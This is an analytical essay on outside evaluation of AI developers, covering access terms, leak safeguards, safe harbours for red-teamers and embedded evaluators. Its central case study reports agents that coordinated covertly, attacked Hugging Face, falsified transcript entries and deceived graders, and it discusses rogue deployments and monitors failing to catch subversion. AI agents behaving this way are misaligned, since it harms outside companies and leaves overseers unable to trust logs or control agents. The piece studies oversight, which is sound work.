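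The word "sufficient" makes the access required depend on the claim being evaluated. An evaluator who is asked whether a monitor works could argue that queries to the model are not sufficient. But the standard doesn't specify what access each claim requires, so the developer and the evaluator still have to agree on that. A shared standard also partly answers the objection that outside evaluations strain a developer's staff, because starting from agreed terms reduces the time spent negotiating.

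The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, presents outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, to be used "where appropriate". On this view, the developer decides when an outside assessment is needed. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, has criticised the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

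Outside evaluators may not be much tougher than internal ones if they depend on the developer for money and future access. An evaluator who publishes a damaging report may not be invited back. Brundage and colleagues propose rules that get stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires auditors only to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods before auditors can move to or from industry jobs, and requires them to have several sources of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

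Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading developers pay into a common fund for evaluators, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. Evaluators would then depend on the goodwill of the industry as a whole rather than of one company, so it would matter a great deal who decides which evaluators get the money.

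Developers can withhold more than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also examines who controls the compute, data and model access, and whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. Its example is Kenya, which had access to models through a joint international test of AI agents. The public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A participant in that position can contribute to a finding but may be unable to check it a year later.

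Evaluators who work permanently in a developer's offices may come to see their hosts as colleagues. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluation organisation's off-site staff review the findings. They also propose that the developer be allowed to redact only sensitive information from a report, and that the evaluator say whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

Their suggestion of "exit clauses" would undo some of this. These clauses, meant to reassure developers worried about their reputation, could let a company withdraw before the findings appear. If companies withdrew only from the audits that went badly, every published report would be favourable, however independent the evaluators were. Requiring every audit to be announced when it starts would at least let the public count the missing reports.

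### Ways to limit leaks

Developers object to deeper access mainly because evaluators could leak model weights or trade secrets. The proposals offer three kinds of protection, each of which also limits what the challenger can prove.

**On-site rooms.** The evaluator works in the developer's building, on the developer's computers, and can't take copies away. Other fields do this routinely. In American patent cases, experts read source code on a secured computer and the other side logs every visit. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems.

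These rules can protect a secret or, like Cybergenetics' terms in *Pickett*, prevent a proper review. Some safeguards in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, such as having the company's lawyers review an evaluator's notes, resemble those terms. Read-only access would let an evaluator see how a monitor is set up but not whether it catches a planted attempt. Charnock and colleagues' main recommendation avoids this problem by giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work.

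Restricting access to a room doesn't prevent evaluators from remembering what they learn there. They may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and those who work for several developers could carry ideas between them. One remedy is a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on certain senior American bank examiners. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. This is a good answer for deliberate leaks but a weaker one for accidental leaks, because an employee changes jobs every few years, while an evaluator might visit three rival companies in a single year.

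On-site work also takes up the developer's time, because staff have to vet the evaluators, supply them with laptops, escort them and answer their questions. Having one staff member coordinate the visit can reduce the disruption, and much of the work resembles what a company does for any new employee. The burden on evaluators is probably heavier, because few organisations can do these evaluations and each long visit takes people away from other tests.

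Developers also worry about lawsuits. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's report, so developers have a reason to keep damaging findings out of writing. But an outside report on a developer's systems could help a litigant such as the New York Times more than months of argument over what the newspaper can search.

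**Staged interfaces.** Evaluators could instead work remotely through an interface to the developer's servers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. In one version, the developer gives the evaluator a mock model and mock data. The evaluator uses these to write and correct the tests, then submits them for the developer to run on the real system.

Designing such an interface is difficult because harmless-looking outputs can reveal a lot. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to be dangerous, but certain products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. They propose a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests. The evaluator must also trust that the developer ran the tests on the right model and returned all the results.

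**Secure enclaves.** An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted even from the owner of the machine. It could remove some of that need for trust:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The processor issues a signed certificate showing that it has loaded exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
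4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

The evaluator never sees the model's weights, and the developer can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tested this method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 processors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the pilot used only small systems not in commercial use. It shows that the method can work but not that it can handle a leading model. Charnock and colleagues say that all parties still had to be online at the same time and that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

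An enclave would suit a dispute like the one over o3's FrontierMath score, where both the problems and the model had to stay secret. It proves that particular weights produced a particular score, but not that customers use those weights, so the evaluator would also have to compare the tested model's answers with the public model's. And because the parties fix the program in advance, an evaluator can't easily investigate an unexpected result.

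### Testing without permission

All these designs are for evaluators whom the developer has agreed to admit. Many challengers instead work from ordinary accounts as red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults. A developer's terms of service often forbid the prompts they need, since someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon looks much like someone who wants to make one.

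The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films, and he published examples. Midjourney banned his account and two more he opened to continue the work. A company that controls the accounts can therefore stop a challenger from gathering counterexamples.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two commitments, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for such tests. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, or suspended researchers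 could have a proper right of appeal.

Criminals could pose as researchers. The proposal limits this danger because it doesn't switch off a model's safeguards for anyone, and researchers who cause harm or ignore the reporting rules would lose their protection. Independent screening may also make it harder for a journalist or an artist to qualify than for a professor.

Researchers also sought legal protection. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. Some researchers feared that getting round a model's safeguards might violate this rule, and asked the US Copyright Office to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other faults in generative AI. The Office declined in October 2024. It found that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from companies' control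 over their own platforms, not from section 1201. That reasoning has some force, because an exemption would not have restored Southen's accounts. But the decision left researchers without a clear answer about when bypassing a safeguard is lawful.

Companies invite some attacks on their own systems. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat GPT-5's safeguards on ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their findings. A programme like this helps the developer fix faults, but a participant who succeeds can't use the result to dispute the developer's public claims.

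Good-faith research and auditing still had no general protection in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues called on developers and governments to create "targeted safe harbors" for such work. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established best practices, and they want to avoid leaving victims with nobody to hold liable. The largest new offers of access later that year went to invited organisations. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised selected evaluators access similar to an employee's, but this does not help testers with ordinary accounts.

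## The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident

METR, the nonprofit that had tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, investigated a real failure at OpenAI that summer. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 joined a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

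METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI published its own report the same day, so readers can compare an outside account of the incident with the developer's.

### The terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

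On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation would not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would help.

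OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Charnock and colleagues had proposed such a statement in their paper on embedded assessments. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

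### How more access changed the findings

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. It later invited the investigators back twice, each time giving them more data or raising the limit on how fast they could use its models.

| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, then 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Message board entries | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million on the last day | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
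| Tokens a minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| State of the findings | No confident conclusions | Main types of message and reasoning; unclear how sophisticated the coordination was | Chronology of the agents' joint projects; false entries in some transcripts |

Some of the early findings were wrong. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. Until then, they also hadn't known that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed.

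The higher token limit mattered because the investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million (an illustrative figure), one pass through 1,300 transcripts would process 6.5 billion tokens, and twelve would process 78 billion. That would take more than 32 hours of continuous processing at 40 million tokens a minute, but just over three hours at 400 million, which leaves time in a two-day visit to read the results and search again.

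### Testing whether the data were complete

A developer that selects the transcripts can leave out important ones, deliberately or by mistake. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could test this selection because the message board was a second record of the same events:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files.
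2. For each message, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the point at which one of the ExploitGym agents had written it.
3. The share of messages it could trace gave an estimate of how much of the activity the transcripts covered.

On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. Because the sample was so small, three successes are compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, because the search missed some authors.

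This result probably helped the investigators get more data. They had asked for a broader set on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take substantial time. In their next draft, the investigators warned that the transcripts they had contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this, collected about 1,200 transcripts with a simpler and broader search, and invited the investigators back.

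The investigators then drew a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more they could identify only the likely author, in most cases because part of that agent's transcript was missing. (The report's table adds up to 101, so one message seems to be counted twice.) They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. This is slightly too confident, since with one untraced message in 100, the true untraced share could be nearly 5%. Their estimate that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity is reasonable, although the sample is also consistent with anything from 86% to 97%.

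Both records came from OpenAI. Anyone hiding an agent from this test would have had to remove both its transcript and its messages, which makes selective disclosure harder but not impossible. The test can't detect agents that communicated only by other routes. OpenAI also copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so some of them could have deleted messages, though the investigators thought this unlikely.

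The investigators also checked their timing of events. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these times from places where an agent had looked up the time. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their estimates for those actions were off by at most a few minutes.

### What the investigators lacked

The day before the two sides agreed on terms, METR had published its own account of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this included running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour, interviewing staff and searching the training data. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. The team at OpenAI got its interviews and most of the transcripts, but it lacked:

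- the main model, an internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted and said its own researchers could not use either;
- direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so the investigators had to request each dataset and ask how staff had compiled it;
- OpenAI's own report, which they did not see before publication;
- freedom to quote the agents' reasoning, because OpenAI allowed only thirty raw excerpts in the public version, citing intellectual property, whereas the private version had more than 100.

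Lack of access to the model was probably the investigators' greatest handicap. They could report what the agents wrote and did, but they could not repeat a run with one change, such as a solvable task or no message board, to see whether the agents still misbehaved. This left them little way to test what had caused the behavior. Restricting access to the model after such an incident was a sensible precaution, although OpenAI could have allowed a supervised test on an isolated machine.

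The limit on excerpts makes the report harder for others to check. The investigators paraphrased the remaining passages and say they were sometimes unsure what the originals meant, but readers cannot compare the paraphrases with the original text.

### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's model

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. It searched and summarised the transcripts, chose passages for the three humans to look at, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

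Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had without AI help. They are right. At the illustrative 5 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts contain nearly 5 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read them once. The investigators would have needed an AI to read the transcripts even on a much longer visit, but that AI did not have to be OpenAI's.

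Using the developer's model weakens an investigation's independence because the developer trained the system that selects what the investigators see. The investigators could check the passages Sol selected, but they couldn't easily find what it had passed over. They knew that Sol had found 96 transcripts with false entries but missed others, including one from the agent that had started the message board. Sol also left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time.

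Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh. The investigators found no instance of Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A model that had cooperated with other agents during the attack might also protect them in its reports.

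A second model from another company could have measured some of these omissions. Suppose it read the same transcripts and flagged 80 with false entries, 64 of which Sol had also flagged. Sol would then have found 80% of the second model's cases, which suggests that the 96 transcripts Sol flagged were about 80% of a true total of 120. This assumes that the two models miss cases independently. If both overlook the same well-hidden ones, the true total is higher. OpenAI would probably not have sent raw reasoning to a competitor's servers, but it could have run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they asked for this.

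### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) agrees with the investigators on most basic facts. Both reports attribute the attack mainly to the internal research model, and both found that agents tried to deceive automated graders much more than they tried to deceive people. Both also blame tasks that were impossible or nearly so. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

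OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could pass off a false solution as genuine. METR and Redwood told Fortune that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them, so the investigators' explanation is more convincing. It also calls for a different remedy, because better protection for the answers would help against theft but not against agents trying to hide their cheating from a grader.

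The reports also appear to contradict each other about tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of their transcripts, though all were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if the agents produced false information, the logs recorded it accurately, and nobody altered the logs afterwards. The investigators found no successful later alterations. OpenAI's statement is still too reassuring, because a false entry misleads a monitor even if nobody edited the log.

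Much of OpenAI's report covers matters that the outside investigators had no permission to examine. It says that cheating became more common during the training runs that led to the main model, and that staff looked into an alert on 27 June and advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded it after studying this one. An outsider could test the monitoring by running it on unrelated incidents and counting its false alarms on ordinary work. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but it hired those advisers itself.

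Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The investigators' list of questions included one about instructions, but their published answer just summarizes them. According to this summary, the instructions allowed only one intended method of attack for each task and warned that any other would fail.

OpenAI had read several drafts of the investigators' report and drew on their work in its own. The investigators had no chance to answer OpenAI's account of the motive before publication. A court that followed equality of arms would not normally let only one side read the other's case in advance.

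### Critics and METR's defence

Critics said that three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. Some objected to the period the investigation covered. Agents had been communicating in unauthorised ways since May, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so they could not trace how the coordination began. One critic argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly once this became clear. Others thought the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decide whether to invite METR again. In their view, OpenAI got credit for accepting outside scrutiny while controlling the extent of it.

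In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about independence. They say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

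This disclosure is useful, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. The statement about redactions doesn't help, because it covers missing information and not softened wording. The interviews had a similar weakness because they depended on staff feeling free to talk. That became harder to assume in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

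Still, OpenAI's right to redact did not keep out every awkward finding. The published report contradicts OpenAI on the motive and describes falsified records. If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of both matters. The pressure on METR probably came more from its need for access than from money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could have paid for the $400,000 of model use. But it needed OpenAI's consent to get the transcripts, the interviews and the higher token limit.

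OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to keep the data in its own offices. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Internal models and public ones

The investigators could not use the model they were investigating, and they read its transcripts with one that OpenAI already sold to the public. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that outside researchers will fall further behind as AI companies keep their best models for their own staff. It gives five causes, starting with the most serious:

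- companies never release some of their best models;
- they release others only after months of internal use;
- public models have safeguards that block some research;
- high prices and usage limits restrict how much work outsiders can do;
- outsiders can't train the models for their own tasks.

The investigators faced three of these obstacles. OpenAI had never released the main model, its safeguards against hacking at first interfered with the analysis, and the original token limit was a tenth of the final one. Within days, OpenAI removed the safeguards, which the investigators describe as crucial, and raised the token limit. A researcher whom OpenAI had not invited would have had to work with the safeguards and the lower limit.

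The essay predicts that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months. It argues that the same delay will matter more as progress speeds up, and illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, while a model three months older makes it twice as fast. Insiders therefore work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. By February 2029 the speedups are 84 and 9, so insiders work about nine times as fast. These figures are speculative and, according to the essay, probably overstate the gap, because AI is likely to speed up outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

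AI companies can object that they need to sell their best models to keep their revenue growing. The essay accepts that general release will probably continue, and gives only about a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 will be the last that almost anyone can buy. But even a delay of a few months would have mattered here, because the investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication. Companies can also object that wider access to their strongest models would make misuse more likely. The essay proposes access only for outside organisations such as safety researchers and auditors, and suggests that giving it to as few as three to five of them might bring most of the benefit.

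A company that investigates its own incident can use its newest model to read the evidence. If outsiders with an older model reach a different conclusion, the company can say their tools were too weak, much as Google said the San Diego team used too little compute. Lending outsiders the newest model would answer that objection, but it would also make them more dependent on the company they are investigating, because that company trained the model and fewer outsiders would have tested it than the older one.

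## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

Most outside tests of AI models have taken place shortly before a release, over a few days or weeks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems for longer periods. OpenAI admitted METR and Redwood to its offices because its agents had already attacked another company.

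### Short tests before release

METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 in a relatively short time, with simple supporting software, and that it expected higher scores with more effort to draw out the model's abilities. The scores were therefore a minimum estimate of what o3 could do, and failure on a task was weak evidence that o3 was unable to do it.

Later tests had the same weakness. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR had no harder tasks ready, so it could not set the bound. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

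For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed for their lowest level of access. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. As the models became too capable for METR's own tasks to measure, its conclusions depended more on the company's information.

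Documents can be more useful to a challenger than a few days with the model. From at least October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal materials, written answers and staff interviews for reviews of its risk reports. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) needed no new experiment to show that this argument was inadequate. It objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests.

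Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, raised a more basic objection to late testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. They can also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which a tester can't examine by querying the finished model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have caught them.

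### The pilot of February and March 2026

METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

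METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. Some earlier agreements had required a company's approval before METR could publish, but this time the companies could not veto the report. They received a draft a week in advance, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

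The companies still had a good deal of control. Any of them could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its information. METR names four participants, but readers cannot know whether a fifth began the process and dropped out. The option to leave mattered even if nobody used it, because METR would have lost much of its work if a company had left late. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

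METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and contested few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It is normal to leave out claims one can't defend, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss because a customer or regulator would want to know which company had the weakest monitoring. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

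### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" in a September essay, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

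Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That pledge is much easier to keep than a promise of employee-like access, since hiring an auditor for a narrow task could fulfill it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

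### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a six-member METR team employee-like access. The team has company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Its members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). METR staff had been working at the company since 12 August on a separate study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

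Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about safety (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious actors, and details of its compute and training are commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish "reasoned conclusions" that the public can use. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

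Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with several more, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Other groups can't repeat a test if the published version redacts the data.

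### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gives each of four organisations a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Goodfire** will study the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct training. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish what it learns.
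- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again.
- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

METR can run saved versions of the model under study, which it could not do in its August investigation. It sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. It would also test OpenAI's monitoring again. In the previous test, which METR reported in October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

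The most complete public terms for these evaluators are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and in Apollo's statements, some of which Mowshowitz quotes. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost as broad as for Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Different for each organisation; includes selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
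| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Payment | None for METR's August–October study; free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI pays for compute |
| Approval of staff | Unclear | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information; for Apollo, an unfavourable finding is not a sufficient reason |
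| Statements by employees | Unclear | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing |
| Internal-only models | Unclear | Transluce can test at least one but cannot publish results about it |
| Disputes | Unclear | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or to the committee directly |

METR has much broader access at Anthropic than Transluce has at OpenAI. But OpenAI's redaction terms look slightly better for the evaluator, because OpenAI has to request a change and Apollo can object if the company is only trying to hide bad news. How much these terms help will depend on who wins when Apollo and OpenAI disagree about whether something is confidential.

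Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction. If METR and Redwood had accepted the same restriction in August, they could not have published their results about the internal research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public will learn only about released models.

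Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also use the AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under. Because readers will see any refusal, OpenAI has some reason to grant requests. But readers may not be able to judge whether the missing material would have changed the result.

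### What Apollo has to refute

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. Apollo's principles call for evaluators to verify or falsify such claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this approach. It will test four claims, which need different evidence.

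The first claim is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control. This is partly a claim about what OpenAI did, so Apollo needs records of the training data, the rewards and any corrections that staff made. OpenAI has promised selected training data and records of such corrections. The second claim is that strong tests do not bring out subversion. Apollo can refute this with one strong test that does. If Apollo finds no subversion, how far that supports the claim depends on how hard it tried.

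The third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One genuine attempt would refute it, but finding that attempt may require nearly all the records. Suppose that it happens once in a million sessions and that Apollo receives a random 100,000 transcripts. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Apollo would probably see no evidence against the claim even if it were false in many cases across the company. If OpenAI chose the transcripts, its method of choosing could raise or lower the chance of Apollo seeing such evidence. The August investigators could use the agents' message board to check how complete their transcripts were. Apollo would need a similar second record, such as compute logs, to check whether it had the relevant sessions.

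The fourth claim is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Apollo could test this by planting attempts, or training models to make them, and measuring the share that the monitors catch. This needs far fewer trials than searching for natural cases, but the result may not carry over to a model that has learned on its own to hide its reasoning.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

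Employees often know why a company made a decision or which test it quietly dropped, which records do not always show. The August investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, and METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic for its autumn study.

Apollo can speak freely only with approved OpenAI employees. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, but this doesn't help an engineer who wants to raise a concern without managers knowing.

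A second rule limits what Apollo can do with the answers. Suppose that an approved employee says a monitor was switched off for a week during training:

1. Apollo cannot publish this on the employee's word. It looks for logs that show the gap.
2. If it finds them, it can report the gap as its own finding, subject to redaction.
3. If it does not, it asks OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming what the employee said.
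4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what it heard.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. One employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and a company should be able to correct an error before it is published. An attestation is also stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, because OpenAI would be responsible for a false one. But OpenAI learns from the request that someone has talked about the monitor, and if only four people knew about it, managers can easily guess who.

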